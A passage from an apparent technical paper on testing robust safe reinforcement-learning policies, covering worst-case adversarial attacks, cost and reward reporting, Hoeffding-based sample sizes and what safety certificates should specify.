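Most robust safe policies have no certificate, so the evidence for their safety comes from tests. These tests should compare κ with the highest cost that any attack causes for each trained policy, not with an average over attacks or training seeds. The attacks should include critic-based adversaries and an adversary trained as an agent against the finished policy, because only the latter plans several steps ahead. Repeating the gradient search with more steps and different starting points also helps, because if the cost is still rising, the search has not found the worst case.

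Each cost should be reported with the reward and episode length, because a robot that stands still or a drone that crashes early can have a low cost. Reporting the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit and the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes would cover two more meanings of safety, and reporting the total cost during training would cover the last. Tests with a larger ε than in training, and with changed physics, show how quickly safety fails when an assumption no longer holds.

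A low average cost is stronger evidence of safety when it is measured over more episodes. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which the risk-sensitive certificates also use, makes no assumption about how total costs are distributed between 0 and 200. After 250 episodes, it guarantees with 99% confidence only that the true average is less than about 19 above the measured one. Reducing this margin to 2 takes about 23,000 episodes, or 4.6 million steps, slightly more than ADV-PPOL used for training in Car-Run. Methods that use the observed spread of costs often need fewer. Tests can also easily miss rare failures. If none of 250 episodes exceeds the cost limit, up to 1.2% of all episodes could still do so, at 95% confidence.

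A certificate needs to state the noise level, the size and norm of the perturbation, the number of steps and the confidence level. It should also state whether the budget applies to each reading or to the whole trip. Over 200 steps, a total budget of 10 cm in the ℓ2 norm covers a constant error of only 0.7 cm per reading.
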